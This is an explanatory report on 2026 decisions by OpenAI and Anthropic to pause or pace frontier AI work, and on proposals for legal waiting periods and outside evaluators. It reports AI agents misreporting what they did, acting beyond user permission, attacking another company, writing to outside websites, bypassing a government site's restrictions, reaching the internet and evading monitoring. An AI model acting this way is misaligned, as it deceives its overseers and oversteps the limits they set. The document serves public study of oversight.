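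GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests of deception and of what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning whether a model stays within what the user has allowed. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

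OpenAI dropped the model's release instead of delaying it for repairs, and moved its effort to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The decision was easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. It was still a sacrifice, because the new model was better at the work people pay for and was only days or weeks from launch.

The two faults also make each other worse. A user can correct an agent that oversteps its instructions if it reports honestly what it did, but if it also misreports its actions, the user may never find out that anything needs correcting.

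### What made OpenAI stop

The pauses can look like proof that written stop rules work or like a reaction to harm OpenAI had already done, depending on which ones people cite.

| What OpenAI stopped | Rule or standard it had beforehand | What had already happened outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model | None that it cited | An unauthorised public posting |
| Research with code and internet tools, July | None that it cited | The break-in at Hugging Face |
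| Parts of Astra's development, August | The Critical threshold | Nothing known that involved Astra |
| The training run of September 20 | The 30-minute alarm rule | Contact with an outside chatbot |
| All tool use by its most capable models, late September | A safety case whose assumption had failed | The same contact, and unauthorised acts on government websites |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A bar for alignment tests | Nothing known that involved this model |

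Astra is the strongest evidence for written rules. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold long before it had a model near it, and it announced the problem within a day of getting the results. Without the threshold, the company would have had to argue about how much hacking ability was too much when the product was nearly finished. GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what the bar was or when OpenAI set it.

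Harm better explains the changes in monitoring. OpenAI had already warned in its 2025 framework that a model with High hacking skills might get around monitoring and the restrictions on its test environment, but it extended its monitoring to all tool use in training and testing only after its agents had attacked another company. The alarm rule is a good one, but OpenAI also adopted it only after that attack.

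Under either explanation, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them, and decided when work could resume. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published on September 29, scientists mostly welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but disagreed about what should follow. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not rest only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that governments should set clear and enforceable rules, and that slowing down wasn't the point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He would slow deployment until developers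 had dealt with the risks, but continue the research needed to understand them.

The comparison with brakes is fair for a known fault, but Baronchelli's research shows that groups of AI agents can behave in ways nobody could predict by testing each agent alone, a problem carmakers rarely have. A model could therefore pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and still cause trouble when hundreds of copies work together.

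Barez also doubted that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared would necessarily fix the underlying cause. In OpenAI's simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published that result, another of its models got onto the internet by a different route. The incident supports Barez's demand for evidence beyond the original tests, though it doesn't show that Astra's result was wrong, since it involved a different model.

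Independent oversight would also help with incidents that a company doesn't disclose. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and that the company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. TechSpot adds that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. That is a long delay for a company that gives its own staff 30 minutes to explain an alarm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

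## Anthropic's dropped pause rule, outside evaluators and delayed training run

In 2023, before OpenAI adopted a stop rule, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026 because it expected its rivals to keep training theirs, but it delayed training its next model nine months later.

### The promise to pause

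The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level had its own security measures and limits on deployment.

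If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The default was to wait, with no time limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote similar frameworks.

The policy did affect at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards, so it applied them when it released the model. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic didn't have to pause, so the release didn't test that harder part of its promise.

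From October 2024, Anthropic's policy also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without comparable protection, much like the clause in OpenAI's framework.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would now "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only if it believed both that it had a significant lead over other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The delay would end when the company had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or when it had used up its lead. Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

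Suppose the safeguards for a new model will take six months to build and Anthropic is two months ahead of its closest rival. Under the old rule it would wait the full six months, but under the new one it would wait at most two and could then continue with the safeguards unfinished. If it had no lead, it would not have to wait at all. The default at the deadline changed from waiting to going ahead, and the deadline now depends on how fast other companies are moving and on Anthropic's own judgment of its lead.

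Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also dropped the pause rule because its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage.

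Roger Dearnaley put the main argument into numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone, even though it considers the race very dangerous.

The calculation assumes that a unilateral stop has no influence on anyone else. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, stopping alone would be better if it had more than about a 57 percent chance of getting the others to slow down too. Few people would put the chance that high, so the argument holds up reasonably well on its own terms. Its weakness is that every developer can make the same calculation about itself, and if each believes that it is the careful one,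 none of them will stop.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. NASA's managers accepted O-ring damage in much the same way. Other critics pointed out that no crisis had forced Anthropic to make the change, since it had raised $30 billion earlier that month. A promise to pause is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. Still, it announced the change openly, which is better than leaving the promise in place and breaking it.

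### Amodei's call to slow down

In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing parts of its work, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, but within weeks it was changing its position. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) on September 2 that the "temporary pace changes" were a good first step, but that he wanted all the leading developers to adopt predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace.

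Dario Amodei went further ten days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that in six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

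Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with third-party evaluators confirming that companies had done so, rather than stopping development. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, and studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believed an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

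Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, common limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators. That was the easiest step to take alone, because a company can let evaluators in without falling behind its competitors.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a dangerous race, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection is a good argument against letting the companies set the pace, but it also supports the outside checks that Amodei was offering.

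### What an evaluator can do from inside

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started embedding a team from METR. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

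A tester who arrives ten days before a launch gets a nearly finished model and can see how it behaves. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trained the model, interview the people involved, read about incidents, and check whether a safeguard described in a report works in practice. The evaluator can start while only the company's staff are using the model, a period that most release reviews miss. In March 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Even a thorough pre-launch test of a model would have missed them, because they were in the monitoring systems.

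Amodei cites banking as a precedent for this arrangement. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American regulator, work year-round at the largest banks. They read internal audits and loan files and talk to managers, so they can spot bad practices long before they show up in the accounts.

But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take back.

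Even legal authority doesn't help if nobody uses it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but were too slow to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. An embedded evaluator could end up with a similar backlog unless the company has a deadline for answering each finding and somebody can act if the company misses it.

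### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team began work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise. It finished on October 29 and published its assessment a week later. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and how much employees used AI.

The best-known result, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is based mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that it rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

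The estimate depends a good deal on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the lower figure could be because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the evidence was mostly about tasks with clear answers, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its access was unusually deep for an outsider but less than many employees have.

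METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

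METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't meaningful when reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9. The public wording understated the acceleration by suggesting a comfortable margin below two, which Anthropic's own analysis didn't support. A tester with access only to the finished model could not have discovered this.

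On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. The threshold is met if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said its conclusion was based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

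A threshold that can be met by expectations sensibly gives early warning, because a company that waits to observe the danger may have no time left to prepare. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its existing models had crossed it. METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had done so. The filing deserves some weight because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in one. Under the February policy, however, meeting the threshold did not automatically lead to a pause.

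### Redactions and independence

METR can't veto Anthropic's decisions, so its influence depends on what it can publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions, say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and freely give its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These terms were better than those of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions.

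But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is credible and fits the case for pacing, since publishing how to do AI research faster would help everybody do it. However, a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would give the same reason. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the same evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed with METR. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but would no longer rely on a single organisation that Anthropic had invited in.

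Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it.

Money is less of a threat to METR's independence. METR doesn't charge developers, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Its November reports also included findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic shortly before its share offering, which is some evidence that friendship hadn't kept METR from criticizing the company.

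METR's reviews can change what Anthropic writes. After reviewing the February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version along the lines they had discussed. Decisions about training or release that Anthropic changed because of an evaluator are harder to find. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Her company was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

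### The terms of the November delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) repeated his view that halting AI development is impossible and undesirable, proposed federal legislation, and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. Anthropic had delayed training its latest model and, as a separate measure, paused releases of advanced models. The Associated Press reported the training delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), while CNN led with the pause in releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

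| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on alignment and on protecting the model's weights |
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
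| Use of each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | The 14 days pass |

Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind the training delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. The 2023 policy would have required such a delay too, but this time Anthropic had not published the standard beforehand. Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell in January whether it has met the standard or just stopped waiting. The same is true of the pause in releases, which had already delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

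Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and was transferring more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of capabilities work. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because a delay is wasted if nobody is assigned to use it, and specialists who have moved to other teams can't quickly return to capabilities work.

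Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half its lead. Yet *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start in January with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

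The two judgements are compatible. Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve alignment, and the people doing that work get the full six weeks even if the capabilities arrive only three days later. But it would be badly misleading to take "six-week delay" to mean that dangerous AI would arrive six weeks later.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that there was no real pause. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the embedded evaluators could if they saw the training schedule from before the decision and the record of how Anthropic used its computers between November and January.

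The 14-day wait is a minimum delay before internal deployment, which few rules cover. It gives staff time to test a new model before it helps build the next one. Lifland estimated that keeping this wait as AI took over more of Anthropic's research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might get longer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, so six 14-day waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on its way to destroying the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. The case for this is strong if one accepts his estimate of the danger. Amodei rejects stopping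 because he believes the risk can become very small if developers make the right choices, and because he expects others to continue.

### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They had been trading for 11 days, following an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

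The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much damage. This weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, at least for a short pause by a company near the front of the field. Amodei has argued for years that safety helps Anthropic recruit, and some investors may agree. The company also had a reputation to repair, because several prominent safety researchers had broken with it and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

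But one morning's trading can't measure the value of caution. New shares often move sharply, and other news may have affected these, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. If investors did react to the delay, they may have liked it because it was short and the research continued. The share price also doesn't reflect the interests of most people affected, including customers who have to wait for a better model and people whom a badly secured one might harm. Investors would face a harder choice if Anthropic extended the delay in January while a competitor released a stronger model.

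## Proposals for compulsory waiting periods and speed limits

Dario Amodei wants the law to make AI companies wait at least 60 days before using a much more capable new model in AI research, but his company, Anthropic, has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. A law could impose the same wait on Anthropic's American rivals, and in the second half of 2026 several people worked out what such a law might require.

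### Waiting alone and waiting together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose companies A and B each have a new model and must decide whether to spend 60 days reviewing it before using it. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to each company, including its profits and its own losses if a model causes an accident.

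| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A goes ahead | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies would rather wait together and get 8 each than both go ahead and get 4 each. But A does better by going ahead whatever B does, because it gets 10 instead of 8 if B waits and 4 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and get 4.

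A legal penalty of 5 for going ahead changes the result. A company that breaks the rule now gets 5 if its rival waits and −1 if its rival doesn't, while waiting would bring 8 or 0, so waiting is better in both cases. If an auditor catches only half of the violations, however, the expected penalty drops to 2.5. A company that trusts its rival to wait will still wait, since cheating would bring only 7.5. But a company that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too, because it gets 1.5 that way and nothing by waiting. At that detection rate, the law works only if each company believes the other will wait.

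A and B could try to sign an agreement instead, but American antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. There is a good reason for the restriction, since companies that can agree to delay products for safety could also do so to keep prices high. A law that orders each company to wait avoids the problem because no company has to make a deal with a competitor.

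Suppose that company C, in another country, doesn't have to obey the law. While A and B wait, C wins some of their customers and catches up, which lowers each one's payoff by 5. Waiting together is then worth only 3 to each, less than the 4 they would get by racing, so both have reason to lobby against the law. If C is so far behind that it lowers their payoffs by only 1, waiting together is still worth 7 to each. This is why so much of the argument over compulsory waits is about how far behind Chinese developers are. But the table includes only the companies' payoffs, and a wait that is bad for A and B could still be good for the people whom an unsafe model would harm.

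### The employees' letter and the evidence for it

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatures later passed 1,300. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

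The open letter from frontier lab employees sets no waiting period, blocks nothing and names no enforcer. A company could support it without changing anything, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The letter still matters because its signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would restrict, and they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

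The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out that the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims, and examined the claims itself in August. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. In one open-ended project on AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested more on qualitative arguments, which IFP couldn't rule out.

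In August it was also unclear whether AI was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own measurements showed faster improvement, but Epoch AI's independent ones did not. METR's November assessment of Anthropic strengthens the case that the acceleration is real, but it doesn't show how dangerous the acceleration is.

IFP proposes conditional pacing, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing into safety research or serving customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A company could evade such a rule by disputing that it had crossed the threshold or by relabelling its research, so IFP's 23 recommendations start with preparation. They include giving CAISI, which tests models for the government, at least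 $84 million a year, and working on technology for verifying agreements.

IFP's best argument for preparing now is that a frightened public will demand action after a serious incident, and politicians may pass a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. Officials who have already debated thresholds are less likely to do that.

### Anna Wang's ten days

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes the most exact rule. A company's staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days after the company filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use matched the filed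 hash, without keeping a copy of the model that somebody might steal.

A legislature would first set the wait at ten days and might eventually raise it to 90. Wang thinks longer waits may become necessary because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only during long jobs or when many agents work together. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into smaller ones. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify.

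Training could continue during the wait. Wang considered also blocking work on the next version, but decided that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. They would also keep finding better methods while they waited and make a bigger jump once training resumed.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a particular incident, and a legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the exemption. For example, if a harmful model were already attacking hospitals and a developer had just trained one that could stop it, holding the new model back for ten days would be absurd.

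The easiest way to evade the rule would be to call ordinary research "safety testing". Testing whether a model can design a better training method looks much like asking it to design one. The hash identifies the model but doesn't show what staff did with it, so the auditor would also need records of its use. A company could also run a version it had never filed. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice this than an auditor who only receives hashes.

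Wang's starting figure of ten calendar days is too low for a full review, though 90 days would be plenty. Ten calendar days contain at most eight working days, well short of the 20 in the European code of practice. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, says at least 20 working days are often necessary for substantially novel systems.

A bigger weakness is that the rule doesn't require anyone to find the model safe. Wang mentions the alternative of making the company wait until it meets some condition, but she prefers a fixed period. When the FDA insisted on two months of follow-up for coronavirus vaccines, it could still refuse the vaccine afterwards. Under Wang's rule alone, a company whose testers found something alarming on day nine could deploy the model on day eleven.

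### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's response to Amodei, wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in about a week, after the employees' letter came out. It calls its proposals tentative and assumes that the federal government would enforce them.

| Option | What it blocks | When it applies | Who checks | How a company might evade it |
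|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | From the government's order until a better rule is ready | Auditors who inspect how the company uses its computers | Prepare training data to use after the pause |
| Computing shares | Most capabilities research, by reserving 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Continuously | Auditors with extensive internal access | Pay another firm to generate training data with the company's model |
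| Older models only | Use of a model in AI research until about nine months after its training | From the end of training | Auditors who examine what the models are doing | Disguise research as testing or safety work |
| Risk limit | Operations that exceed a set level of risk, such as 1 percent a month | Throughout each assessment period | Several outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors |

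The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, then replace it with either computing shares or the ban on newer models, and introduce a risk limit once assessors were good enough to run it. If dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away, the government could skip the pause.

Under computing shares, a company could use only 5 percent of its computing for capabilities research. A company that now used half its computing for that research would have to cut it by 90 percent. Because safety and capabilities work are often hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. The main drawback is that researchers may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which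 would make the experiments less relevant to real models.

Letting only older models do AI research would slow progress a lot if new models greatly speed up research, and only a little if they hardly help. This makes the rule attractive to people who disagree about the danger. Customers would also probably use a model for months before it could help build its successor. They would find some of the faults that a laboratory misses, and much of the nine months would therefore become a kind of review.

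The other options do less to help reviewers examine a particular model. If companies had to use all their computing to serve customers during the pause, their safety teams would have none for large tests. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some computing for these teams but admits that this would make the pause harder to verify. Reserving a share of computing for safety research would support a lot of this work, but it would not give anyone time to review a new model before it went into use.

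A risk limit would make the whole system depend on review. The example limit of 1 percent a month applies to the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity. Three companies at that limit would together reach about 40 percent in 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous compared with the one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that American aviation rules allow. It chose the figure because it estimates a 75 percent risk if companies race, and doubts that the United States, acting alone, could get far below 40 percent while staying ahead of China. These figures are guesses, and nobody can measure a 1 percent monthly chance of something that has never happened.

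In August the group considered a risk limit the best long-term system, but by November 30 one of its members was warning against using anything similar yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so the companies might go on much as before "with a stamp of approval". He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. His criticism is persuasive against a system that relies on assessors alone, but weaker against one that also has a fixed wait the assessors can't shorten.

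### Amodei's five principles

Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation on November 30:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
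3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and several would apply long before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued for this nearly two years earlier, because a model can do harm through internal use and can be stolen before release. A waiting period before internal use doesn't solve theft, since the weights already exist during the wait.

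The speed limit is new. In Anthropic's voluntary version, the waiting period starts when training ends. Amodei wants to stop companies from letting AI build its own successors without human involvement or understanding, but he doesn't object to using AI for routine work such as filtering data. A company could try to evade the limit by improving its models in small steps and claiming that none was "significantly" more capable than the one before. Comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, as Wang does, would help prevent this.

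The second principle depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have met that threshold. A published threshold is better than the unexplained letter Anthropic received in June, but someone still has to predict whether a model will cross it. Lifland expects arguments over these predictions to be unavoidable, but he would still give the government the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks and benefits.

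Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's general standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Of all these proposals, Amodei's would do the most for review, because evaluators would have time, access and a government that could act on their findings. But the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would restrict only the use of a model to improve other models. The company could sell the model from the first day unless the mandatory tests delayed it. This may be better than delaying the public release while allowing the company to use the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays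 development and internal use, because the company could otherwise keep using the model to build a better one while outsiders have little chance to learn what it can do.

### How much time the waits would gain

Amodei's waiting period would probably gain much less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting.

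Lifland's own estimates, which also come from the group's modelling, are similar. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls both estimates highly uncertain.

How long reviewers have with each model matters more to them than when superintelligence arrives. A 60-day wait for every new model the rule covered would include about 43 working days, more than four times what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. So a rule that hardly slows AI could still greatly change the review of new models, if reviewers got access on the first day and had enough staff to use the time.

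Companies seem able to use a waiting period productively. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its recent delay. But that was mostly repair work, so a law meant to get models examined would have to require testing.

### China and the limits of an American rule

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow AI development for a while without losing to China. It put the American lead in August at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot by copying American models and methods and would have less to copy. Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their model weights. Without that protection, China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one.

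On these figures, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait looks tolerable, though barely so if China keeps advancing at its present speed. IFP is more worried about handicapping American companies. It thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a rule in the United States, while a reliable agreement with China would probably need new verification technology. That is a good reason to fund the technology now, even if no one signs an agreement.

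Lifland objects that an American rule would gain far too little time. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei, who rejects a pause, also worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and a few more months of competition with China won't settle that.

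### The White House and the value of what people would lose

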